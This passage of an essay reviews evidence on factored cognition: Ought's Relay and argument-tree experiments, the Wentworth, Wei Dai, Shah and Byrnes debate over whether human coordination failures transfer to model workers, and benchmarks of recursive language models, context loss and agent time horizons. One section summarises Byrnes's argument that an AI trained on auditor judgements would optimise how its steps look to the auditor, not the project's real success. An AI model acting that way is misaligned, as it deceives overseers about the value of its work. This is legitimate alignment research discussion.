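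The gain from depth 1 to depth 2 was only a claim or two, and Ought said that its results did not show whether the depths differ significantly. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text, up to 600 characters compared with 400 at depth 1. This comparison matters most for factored cognition because deeper trees need to do something that shallow ones can't. The experiment gave no clear evidence that they did.

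The results also depended heavily on how Ought combined the judgements, because people disagreed widely about the same step. Suppose four judges give a step probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average is 25%, but the 25th percentile, which gives more weight to the doubters, is 17.5%. A step passed only if the combined figure exceeded a chosen threshold. The depth-2 result in the table uses the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so a single very sceptical judge could usually get the whole claim rejected. When Ought used the median and a threshold of 75% instead, the share of accepted claims that were true fell from 91% to 60%, and accuracy fell to 55%.

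Ought picked the settings in the table after seeing the data. The same tuning gave 55% at depth 0, where the judges knew nothing, so part of the 69% is probably due to tuning as well. A new set of claims, judged with the settings fixed in advance, would give a fairer figure.

Sceptics were useful because judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Adding more judges with the same tendency would make the average steadier but not more accurate. But giving sceptics a veto means rejecting more true claims as trees grow. If judges pass a sound step nine times out of ten, and their mistakes on different steps are independent, a true claim with four steps is accepted 66% of the time. With 20 steps, it is accepted 12% of the time. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually do better than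 trees of depth 2, but that would require much more reliable judgements on each step.

Some mistakes came from what the judges could not see. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. Ought wrote the general problem in terms of a claim *S*, a quote *q* and the full text *t*:

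P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The quote makes the claim likely, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. The rebuttal could quote at most 200 characters, while the relevant context might be spread over a 5,000-character review. A careful judge could still get this wrong, and so could any number of additional judges shown the same quotes.

Other steps contained the necessary clues, but judges missed them. In one argument, the smaller claims showed that a reviewer was glad a film was spreading despite a ban in China, and that the film made political statements. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the political statements were spreading. This did not follow, because the reviewer had been excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert writing the rebuttal could not point this out, because rebuttals had to consist of quotes. Ought proposed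 letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals, but had not yet tried it.

When judges rejected true claims, it was often because the experts who wrote the claims and arguments had made mistakes. In other cases, the evidence was hard to quote. For example, a reviewer can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence, and a few short extracts will not show this.

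At depth 2, judges made about 32 judgements per claim to settle what one person could settle by reading a page. This overstates the extra work involved in the intended use, because Ought chose short reviews to stand in for material that a judge could not read or understand. The claims may also have been unusually favourable, because Ought's employees wrote them and were told to choose claims that suited trees of depth 2.

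### How people have read the results

Goldhaber later said he could not conclude much from Relay about the larger scientific question. The groups had found the problems hard, and he did not know whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software. He drew mostly practical lessons from it. He wanted software that lets people hide details from the next reader, and he began to plan sub-tasks by first deciding what each should return to the person who asked for it.

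John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in an essay he called a rant that Relay had plainly failed and that anyone with experience of real companies should have expected this. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work. Eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

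Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's account. The complaint about the notes does match, but Prize Strings doesn't fit an account in which progress was never cumulative. The four solved problems took about six turns each on average, but we can't tell from the totals how often six people each added something and how often five achieved little before a sixth started again. If the second happened often, the relay deserves less credit than its four solutions suggest, because in those cases one talented person solved the problem.

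The participant's story closely resembles Shah's sketch of how a 45-minute problem might go, and Shah later cited his forecast as evidence that he had anticipated the results. But he estimated a slowdown of more than 50 times for a five-hour problem, and Ought's problems were much shorter. Shah has suggested, without much confidence, that the players would have done significantly better if they had agreed on a protocol in advance. He and Wentworth agree that Relay went badly, but Shah expects models to avoid some of the difficulties that people had.

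Goldhaber's caution is right if only Relay is considered, since so many things could have caused its failures. Wentworth's view gains some support from the tree experiments, where work was again slow and trees went unfinished, even with different software and tasks. These participants were often skilled and had chosen to take part, so the low effort or ability that limits some paid crowd work can't easily explain all of these problems. But failure would have been much stronger evidence if a stable, practised team had used a well-tested method on problems that its members could certainly solve alone, and none of the experiments met all these conditions.

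Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, made a similar complaint about the argument experiment. He commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned. Nobody replied. The next entries listed on Ought's project page, from September 2022, are the tutorial on recipes for language models and a software library for writing such programs.

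## Why do some expect the human limits to carry over, and others not?

Wentworth's complaint about Relay was part of a larger argument he made in 2022, that the way people fail to divide up thinking is good evidence about how AI workers will fail. He warned readers that he was giving his raw intuitions, which were harsher than his considered view. Wei Dai and Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments because they doubted that companies and bureaucracies show much about groups of models. Neither claimed that factored cognition would succeed, and Wei Dai was rather sceptical of HCH.

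### Wentworth's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People split cognitive work badly, as anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen.
2. They do so largely because good coordination is scarce, and so are good interfaces, meaning the ways in which people working on different parts pass each other what they need.
3. The workers in HCH and similar proposals imitate people.
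4. Groups of such workers will therefore run into the same limits.

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. Neither of them knows both the law and what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could program did far better than a designer and an engineer working together. The problem can arise even when the lawyer is honest and skilled, and people have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to find a remedy. But one commenter thought the problem was how little two human brains can communicate to each other, which might not limit models in the same way.

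Another commenter objected that companies keep hiring, which would make no sense if extra people added nothing. Wentworth answered that a group can always match its best member by letting that person do the whole job. Factored cognition requires the group to succeed without anyone doing a large part of the work. A third commenter guessed, based on a handful of projects, mostly in programming, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. By that rule, 100 people work ten times as fast as one person and use ten times as much labour for the same result. Splitting up the work would then make sense only for someone who cared much more about speed than about total labour.

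*How to partition teams to move fast?*, a debate about organising large projects, is about the same trade-off. One participant argued that anyone directing more than ten people has to divide the work somehow, as SpaceX did early on by splitting it into structures, avionics, propulsion and launch. The other thought narrow interfaces between the parts let people work in parallel but make them much less efficient. These parts are large and their owners know what they are building, so successful companies are better evidence for coarse division than for dividing work into ten-minute pieces, as Ought did.

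Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, as on production lines and in competitive markets, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. But he thought that using factored cognition to solve AI alignment would require splitting every sub-problem, so a single one that nobody could split would block the solution. If people had a 99% chance of being able to split each sub-problem, independently of the others, the chance that they could split all of them would be 37% for 100 sub-problems and less than 1% for 500.

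The calculation assumes that the group needs every sub-problem solved and cannot work around a blocked one. It also assumes that no worker can solve the difficult piece whole. The factored cognition hypothesis does rule that out for pieces that take longer than ten minutes, so one such problem would refute it. A pipeline has no such limit, so its designer can give the piece to a more capable model or let the model work on it for longer.

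### Would copies have trouble coordinating?

Wei Dai's reply drew on the economics of organisations. Economists have long asked why large firms exist when everyone could work as an independent contractor, and why dealings between people are so wasteful. Their answers depend on people wanting different things. A contractor, for example, may exaggerate how hard a job is to get a higher price, so the client spends time checking. Wei Dai argued that if everyone in these theories wanted the same thing, most of the waste would disappear. Copies of one person would be much closer to sharing the same goals than a company's staff are. Labour for coordination would also be nearly free, since the tree can always add more workers.

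Wentworth doubted that more coordinators would help much. If they did, he would expect companies to spend the largest share of their budgets on them, and most companies don't. But he also suggested two reasons companies might hire too few: managers may not want rivals for influence, and very good coordinators are extremely expensive. Neither reason would apply to copies of a model that is already good at coordinating, so company budgets are fairly weak evidence about models.

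His answer about shared interests was stronger. He had studied the same branch of economics and concluded that a major difficulty was credit assignment, working out which contributions made a result good or bad. Suppose a tree's estimate of the number of cells in a frog is a thousand times too high. Even if everyone wants the right answer, someone still has to find out whether the mistake was in the frog's volume, the cell's volume or the division.

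Prices are useful for a similar reason. Besides giving people a motive to work, they let people see what something costs others. During the pandemic, the members of one commenter's shared house spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house $1 per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. This put the cost of one infection to the house at about $1 million. The price greatly reduced the negotiating, even though the housemates already trusted each other to report risks honestly.

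Wei Dai agreed that prices can help people who share a goal, but added that people with different goals have a reason to distort those prices. He asked Wentworth how experience with human institutions could show that credit assignment would stay hard without such motives, when nearly everyone in those institutions has a reason to claim more credit. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and did not try to game the credit, but still had plenty of coordination problems. He conceded that people hide evidence against their own answers partly by reflex. If so, a faithful imitation of a person would do it too.

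These examples make it doubtful that shared goals are enough, but they don't show that coordination must stay hard. In the shared house, a simple rule removed most of the trouble once somebody thought of it. Another commenter suggested that a tree could spend 90% or even 99% of its work on tasks such as designing incentives and checking its own workers. Wentworth replied that the tree would have to do all that work itself, and that the work looked about as hard as the alignment problem the tree was meant to solve. This is a serious difficulty for HCH, but it matters less for an ordinary pipeline, because its human designers can work out many of the rules before the first model call.

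### Shah's four disanalogies

Shah offered four disanalogies, which are differences between human and model workers said to prevent conclusions about one from carrying over to the other. He thought they explained more of his disagreement with Wentworth than any ignorance of how companies work.

Shah's first point was that people in bureaucracies often do not seem to be working towards the bureaucracy's purpose. Wentworth asked why imitations of people would be different. Shah replied that he was picturing a system with roughly human competence that tries to do its task, without a person's other wants. He admitted that producing such a system might be the hard part, but he thought that even copies with human desires would have less office politics, because they would all be the same.

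Wentworth objected that harmful habits can spread through an organisation without anyone intending it. A manager who sincerely overrates her own department may win it more money and staff, and her way of thinking then gains influence. Copies arranged in a tree could likewise pass a persuasive answer upwards whether or not it was right. Shah agreed that this could become a major problem, but he knew of no good evidence that it is bad enough on its own to make teams worse than individuals.

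Shah also argued that models can share a protocol, a set of rules for working together, with much less training time than people need. Suppose a protocol takes 100 hours to design and ten hours to teach to one worker. Designing it and teaching it to 1,000 people takes 10,100 hours. With 1,000 copies of one model, it takes 110 hours, because the developer has to teach the model only once. Designers can therefore use a much more elaborate protocol with models.

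Wentworth accepted this point but was still moderately sceptical about how much it would help in practice. He said that if so much depended on it, proposals like HCH should give it a more central place, and researchers should already be testing protocols on people. Ought's work had come close to this, but months of play had produced no good general strategy. Copying makes a protocol easy to teach, but somebody still has to find a good one. Models may also help with the search, since a developer can test many protocols without recruiting new people each time.

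Size was another difference. If each worker can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or roughly 10³⁰. After 33 rounds, the tree would already have more workers than there are people alive. Shah expected the approximation to be poor, but thought a group that large could use strategies no human organisation can. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any scheme by supposing that everything changes at some enormous size.

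Shah then narrowed his claim, saying that size is a reason for hope only if a small group already does somewhat better than one worker, and a medium-sized group better than a small one. He mainly used the point to caution against trusting intuitions about what an enormous tree could never do. It has little bearing on current pipelines, which are far smaller.

Finally, Shah pointed out that outsiders notice large organisations and impose rules on them that small teams can ignore. He assumed that this would not happen to groups of AI workers in an alignment scheme. One reply was that developers would impose burdens too, for example by requiring every worker to keep its reasoning clear enough for a person to check. Shah was unsure how much of a burden that requirement would be, but he expected developers to choose their feedback more carefully than the public chooses rules for bureaucracies.

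Shah and Wentworth disagreed less than the argument suggests, since both expected copies of themselves to be able to cooperate. Shah expected a group of his copies to do much better than he could alone, provided they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth also thought a small team of his copies would do far better than he would, but he expected them to refuse to run a bureaucracy. They would form small teams that worked in person, with forums for sharing results and bounties for solving problems. He was skeptical of putting them in a tree where each sees one question for a few minutes.

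### Leaky abstractions

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who had worked on many engineering teams, explained why such a tree might fail even if everyone in it cooperates. Engineers divide a design using abstractions, simplified descriptions that let one person use a part without knowing how it works. An abstraction is leaky if something it leaves out turns out to matter. Byrnes thought all abstractions are leaky, so team members have to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge of the project overlaps heavily.

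In his last job, he often worked on a project's algorithms, checked the specifications of its lasers and chips, and worked out what its users needed. He was not the best person for each of these jobs. But sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, and someone who was shown only the laser would probably look for a better laser instead. Similarly, a problem with a chip sometimes goes away once someone realises that the users need something slightly different.

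Byrnes granted that ten people can design a better and more complex product than any one of them could. He did not think 100 people could replace them by each spending a tenth of the time, because nobody would understand enough to notice that the team had divided the work badly.

In a meeting, an engineer can warn a colleague when he suggests something she tried last week that didn't work. In Ought's trees, she would already have answered her own question and left. Her colleague would get the warning only if he knew to ask for it, or if she had guessed that somebody would need it.

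None of this depends on people having different interests, so Wei Dai's main reply doesn't address it. It may depend on how much one worker can know. A model with broad technical knowledge might spot a connection between the laser and the algorithm that a human specialist would miss, but only if it could see that both were part of the project. Showing every worker the whole project would also help, but it would mean giving up the defining feature of factored cognition, that each worker sees only a small part.

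### Do models still imitate people?

Researchers hoped that a model trained only to copy a person, as in the original plans for HCH, would be about as trustworthy as that person. For a system like that, Wentworth's third premise is true by design.

It describes the leading models of 2025 and 2026 less well, because their developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning after training them on general text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and the developer rewards it for the result, for instance when a program it has written passes a set of tests. The reward does not depend on whether a person would have taken the same steps. A model trained this way can become faster and more persistent than the people whose text it learned from, so limits that come from human speed or patience may not apply to it.

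That weakens Wentworth's argument, but much of it still holds. Rewarding a model for solving problems by itself does not directly teach it to write a sub-question for a worker who knows nothing else about the project. Such a model might be far better than a person at programming but no better at explaining what it needs from someone else. A developer could reward a whole group of model workers for their joint result, but if a group of 20 failed, the developer would have to work out which of them to correct, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Leaky abstractions would also remain, because they come from the structure of the work and not from how the workers learned.

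Reinforcement learning can also undermine the shared aims that Wei Dai and Shah relied on. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes considers an AI that proposes one step of a project at a time. A human auditor sometimes judges how good a step looks before anyone carries it out, and the AI learns only from those judgements. Byrnes argues that this AI would care about how its next step looks to the auditor, not whether the project succeeds. Workers in a tree who all learned this way could be copies of one model and still have no common goal.

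The auditor would also have trouble giving the right rewards. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper the steel for bolts. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. To steer the project, she would have to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a thousand that look much like it. Byrnes thinks she would end up redoing much of the project herself.

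Byrnes was writing about a hypothetical AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a brain does, and he warned that his argument might not apply to language models. His argument shows how copies could come to have different aims, but it isn't evidence that today's models do. He was more optimistic about the safety of a system that learned almost entirely from human text, because he expected it to make only the kinds of plans that people typically make. Reinforcement learning may help models overcome some human limits, but it also weakens that reason for trusting them.

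### Experiments that could settle the disputes

Researchers could test most of these disagreements by running the same tree under different conditions. To test whether shared aims matter, they could reward some groups of model workers for the final answer and others for getting their own contributions accepted. Wei Dai's view implies that the groups with a common reward should waste much less effort. If both kinds of group do equally badly compared with one model that sees everything, differing interests are not the main problem.

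Researchers could test credit assignment by planting a wrong answer somewhere in a tree of subquestions, telling the workers only that the final result is wrong, and counting how often they find the cause. Wentworth would expect the workers to struggle even when they all want to find it.

Testing Shah's point about protocols would require two sets of problems. One group of copies of a model would develop rules on the first set, and new copies would use those rules on the second. If the rules are as valuable as Shah expects, the new copies should do better than both copies without the rules and one worker given the same total time. People could take part in the same experiment, as Wentworth wanted, which would also show how a practised team would have done at Relay.

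Byrnes's claim implies that, on a design problem with closely connected parts, ten workers with an hour each would do much better than 100 workers with six minutes each, even though the total time is the same. He would expect the gap to be especially large if the ten can talk freely. Researchers could test this, then give the 100 workers a shared record of the project and see how much of the gap disappears.

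The natural way to test the imitation premise is to compare the same model before and after its reinforcement learning. The training will probably also improve the model when it works alone, so the comparison should measure whether the tree improves more than the single model does.

Other parts of the dispute are harder to settle. Researchers can test whether trees improve as they grow from ten workers to 1,000, but they cannot run a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ workers. They also cannot easily show that a problem is impossible to split, because a failed attempt may only mean that nobody has found the right way yet. A long run of successes would make Wentworth's unsplittable sub-problem less likely, but such a sub-problem could still turn up in the next project.

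## Do model workers lose context as people do?

People lost context in three ways in Relay and Ought's trees. Some Relay players had too little time to read the notes, some of Ought's judges never saw the sentence they needed, and other judges overlooked a clue on their screens.

Longer turns would have helped the Relay players, and one more quotation would have helped the judges who were missing a sentence. Neither change would have done much for judges who overlooked information they already had. A model worker might avoid one of these three problems and still have the other two.

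### Reading time

A ten-page note has about 5,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person needs twenty minutes to read it, twice as long as a Relay turn, so a player could only skim it and guess what mattered. For a language model, the same note is about 6,700 tokens, which are the words and word fragments that models process. A model can take in all of them in a single call, usually within seconds. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, accepts up to 272,000 tokens at once (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, *Recursive Language Models*, 2025), or roughly 200,000 words. A person would need more than 13 hours to read that much.

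Relay players also had to read notes that earlier players had already read. Suppose each of 41 players, as many as in the longest chain, reads everything so far and adds 120 words. Together they would read about 98,000 words, which would take six and a half of their combined seven hours. Model workers in the same chain would read about 131,000 tokens in total. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 answered questions about single inputs of that length for an average of 14 cents each.

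The total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a chain ten times as long needs about 100 times as much. A developer can still waste money on a long enough chain. But at Relay's scale, slow reading explains much of what went wrong for people but would hardly affect a model.

### Present but unused

A model can take in a text without making good use of it. How much it misses depends on what the question requires. Zhang and colleagues used three tasks with inputs of adjustable length:

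- S-NIAH hides one phrase or number in unrelated text and asks for it. Only one item matters, however long the text is.
- OOLONG gives a long list of short questions and asks, for example, whether more of them ask for a thing or for a description. Nearly every line matters.
- OOLONG-Pairs uses the same kind of list but asks for all the pairs of entries that meet some condition. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs.

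GPT-5 found the hidden phrase reliably even in long inputs. It scored 44% on OOLONG with inputs of 131,000 tokens. On OOLONG-Pairs, with inputs of only 32,000 tokens, it scored 0.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong pairs. Qwen3-Coder, a large open-weight model, scored 36% on OOLONG and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs. All of these inputs fit in GPT-5's context window, so its low scores can't be due to missing text.

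People would also fail OOLONG-Pairs if they had to answer after reading the list once. They would do better with paper, time and a system for working through the pairs. GPT-5 may therefore fail more because it tries to make an enormous number of comparisons without such a system than because it overlooks individual lines.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) collects older findings that models give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long input and too little to the middle, and that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. A model can therefore write a fluent page that is wrong in the few places where an early detail mattered, and a reader may not notice.

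The percentages will go out of date sooner than the pattern. OpenAI's newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, probably do better than GPT-5 at any given length. Even older models differ widely. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on 20 OOLONG questions with inputs of about 1,000 to 65,000 tokens. GPT-5's inputs were longer, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

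Zhang and colleagues found that splitting up the input consistently beat giving GPT-5 the whole text only above about 16,000 tokens. The ten-page Relay note is less than half that long. A model given the whole note will usually do better than one given a tenth of it.

### Pointers for models

Zhang and colleagues compared plain GPT-5 with a recursive language model, which can call itself on parts of a long input. This method is the closest successor to Ought's pointers, references that let a worker pass a novel to another worker without opening it.

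For the OOLONG question about whether things or descriptions are more common, the system stores the whole list as a variable in a programming environment. The first call, or root, receives only the list's length, its opening words and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes a short program, which might split the list into batches of 50 lines and send each batch to a new call to label every line. The environment runs the program and stores the labels in more variables, and the root receives only a short excerpt of anything the program prints. The root can then write more code, for instance to count the labels, until it sets a variable that holds the final answer.

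The calls that label the lines don't need to include the purpose of the count, so their sub-tasks are self-contained in Ought's sense. But Ought's participants had to write every sub-question by hand, whereas a two-line loop can send out thousands. The root can also open any part of the text if a label looks odd, while a participant could read only 650 characters.

The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers are scattered across several of 1,000 documents.

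| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one call | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no sub-calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of sub-calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the model and searching it with code. Delegation added only three points. It mattered more on OOLONG, where code alone can't determine what kind of answer a question calls for, and the version without sub-calls did worse than plain GPT-5. With sub-calls to the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 did better than when it read everything itself. This setup also cost more, an average of 43 cents per OOLONG question instead of 14, partly because a few runs went on for a long time without finding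 an answer.

These results support decomposition for tasks whose steps are easy to plan. LongCoT-mini is a harder test, with problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% as a recursive model. Its score rose from 36.6% to 93% on chess, but fell from 26% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11% on computer science. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to break the problems down, the scores recovered to 32% on mathematics and 46% on computer science. Turkomatic's crowd had similar trouble planning its own work, while CrowdForge's workers did well with stages that somebody else had planned.

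A model can learn to delegate, though. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 records of Qwen3-Coder working recursively. Qwen3-8B's scores rose by a median of 28%, even though the training problems were unrelated to the test problems. Every copy of the trained model now has this skill, which is the advantage Shah expected from shared protocols. Ought's participants never found a good general strategy, but their questions were more open-ended than the problems in Zhang's study.

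Wang's later test was less favourable. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on OOLONG when it read the whole input, 60% with one level of sub-calls and 55% with two. On the hidden-phrase task, DeepSeek v3.2's score fell from 100% without sub-calls to 85% with one level and 70% with two, while its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 and then 345. DeepSeek's OOLONG score rose from 0% to 42.1% with one level, but according to Wang's debugging notes, the plain model had found the answers and scored zero because it wrote them out at length in the wrong format.

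Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so a drop from 85% to 70% is only three questions. Some of the recursive failures were also formatting errors, as when Kimi K2 returned a line of code that would print the answer. Still, Kimi K2's OOLONG score fell too far to dismiss, and the fall fits the second crowdsourcing prediction, that splitting should help less as individual workers become more capable. Kimi K2 could already handle inputs of this length, so the sub-calls mostly added opportunities for error.

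Results on deeper trees are also mixed. GPT-5 kept improving on OOLONG-Pairs as Zhang and colleagues allowed more levels, although that test has only 20 questions. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48% with one level to 26% with two. The model often made coding mistakes, and with another level of recursion the sub-calls made them as well. Each extra step in Ought's trees of arguments also added another chance of error.

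### What the next call never sees

Calls to a language model are stateless, so the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If one worker finds that a file format changed in March, the next worker will have that information only if the system includes it in the new input. A chat program seems to remember a conversation because it sends the earlier messages again each time. Every new model worker therefore starts like a Relay player opening the document for the first time, though the model reads faster.

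Two theoretical papers make this explicit. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the system keeps a stack of texts, one for each unfinished call, and the running model sees only the top one. When a call finishes, it passes only its answer back to the call that made it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar definition, under which the whole computation has no answer if even one sub-call never returns. Wentworth similarly worries that a single sub-problem that nobody can split could keep the whole problem from being solved.

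The worker that writes a sub-question may leave out a fact that the answer depends on, because it fails to identify the fact as relevant. The worker that answers may leave out a doubt or a side discovery because the sub-question didn't call for it. Faster reading and a larger context window don't help with either problem.

In a clear example from Wang's logs, DeepSeek v3.2 had to find "magic numbers" hidden in a supplied text. With two levels of sub-calls, it answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, the counts of protons or neutrons that make a nucleus unusually stable, and they had nothing to do with the text. Wang says deep recursion made the model follow its input less closely. A simpler explanation is that some call received the question without the text and answered from general knowledge. A person would probably have asked which text the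 question was about. A model's broad knowledge can let it answer correctly despite missing context, but it can also keep the worker that receives the answer from noticing that context was missing.

Summaries are another kind of hand-over. When a long piece of work no longer fits in the context window, many systems use compaction, which replaces the earlier material with a summary. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 as a compaction agent that read documents until the window was full, summarised them and read more. It scored 70.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 88% for GPT-5 when the same documents were stored in a variable it could read with code, without sub-calls, a difference of about 26 questions out of 150. Compaction probably did worse because the model has to guess which details will matter later when it writes a summary, whereas with code it can go back to the original.

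But to save money, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model than GPT-5, write those summaries, so a poor summariser may explain some of the loss. With Qwen3-Coder the gap was smaller, 38% against 46%. BrowseComp-Plus is better evidence of loss through summaries than OOLONG-Pairs, where the compaction agent scored 0.1 and the recursive model 58. The OOLONG-Pairs input was short enough to fit in GPT-5's window, and the agent cost about as much as a single plain call, so it probably never summarised anything.

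Developers have a remedy that Ought lacked. People cannot write down everything they thought during ten minutes, but a program can save every word that a model produced and let later workers search it. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a forerunner of recursive language models in which a helper continues from the record of its earlier work when a worker calls on it again. That breaks Ought's rule that every worker starts fresh, and it would have spared Relay players much of their trouble.

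However, a saved record only helps if a worker thinks to look in it. Byrnes's worry about narrow tasks involves a colleague who is about to repeat last week's failed experiment. That colleague would have to search the record for a failure he doesn't know about. Giving him the entire record solves that problem, but he may overlook the relevant line in the longer input.

### When one worker can do hours of work

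The other way to lose less context is to hand work over less often. Model workers now take on much larger pieces of a task than a person can finish in a ten-minute turn. A single call may still be short, but an agent, a model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor, can continue for hundreds of calls without anyone dividing up the task.

One common measure is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, or 72 Relay turns. This estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to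 66 hours, because few of the test tasks were that long.

OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimated how often its agents completed real tasks that its own researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole increase. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that people outside the company are also delegating longer tasks. The share of individual users who gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours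 rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

Ought expected its Relay problems to take one person between 20 and 90 minutes. A developer today would give any of them to a single agent. Relay's evidence about ten-minute turns therefore doesn't show how large a problem a group of model workers can solve. It is still useful for understanding hand-overs, though there are far fewer of these when each worker takes a larger piece. Suppose a job takes 40 hours, the workers do it in sequence, and each hand-over has a 98% chance of preserving some fact that the last worker will need. With ten-minute turns there are 239 hand-overs, and the fact has less than a 1% chance of reaching the last worker, compared with 83% for four-hour turns, which require only nine.

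The calculation makes long runs look better than they are, because a long run can contain its own hand-overs. Zhang and colleagues write that long tasks routinely involve tens of millions of tokens. Ten million tokens would fill GPT-5's window about 37 times. If the agent uses compaction, it continues each time with only a summary of its earlier work, and the person who set the task doesn't see these hand-overs.

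People also still supply some of the missing context. In an earlier report under the same title, from September, OpenAI found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might supply a forgotten fact, make a correction or reflect a change of mind, so the figure doesn't measure lost context alone. Each person also has more agents to keep informed. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

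The tasks agents can complete reliably are much shorter than the headline figures suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) asked how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time. A forecast based on benchmarks gave 26.7 hours, which he found was 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the estimate from Google's. Those ratios imply tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, close to the length of a Relay turn. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, which would lower any worker's success rate. Still, a developer who needs most pieces to be right the first time, without anyone intervening, has a reason to keep them small.

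The evidence for long runs is also strongest on work that a program can check. In November, METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon measure, published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that includes tasks calling for more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ought wanted to answer questions such as what career a person should pursue, which are much closer to these tasks than to fixing a program. A run of several hours gives a model more time to work on such questions, but there is less reason to expect a good answer.

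## Are the errors of model workers more alike than those of people?

A common safeguard against mistakes is to give several workers the same sub-task and use the majority answer. Suppose three people each read a receipt correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least two of them will be right about 90% of the time. But if all three misread the same smudged receipts in the same way, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, as often as one person.

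A developer can add redundancy to a pipeline just as easily, often by calling the same model several times. How much this helps depends on error correlation, which is how much more often workers make mistakes on the same items than they would by chance.

### What is another vote worth?

Score each worker 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let σ² be the variance of that score. If every pair of workers has error correlation ρ, the share of *N* workers who are wrong has variance

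σ²/*N* + (*N* − 1)ρσ²/*N* = σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]/*N*.

The first term comes from the workers' separate mistakes and shrinks as the group grows. The second comes from mistakes they share, and it approaches ρσ² however many workers there are. For *M* independent workers, the variance would be σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of workers:

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

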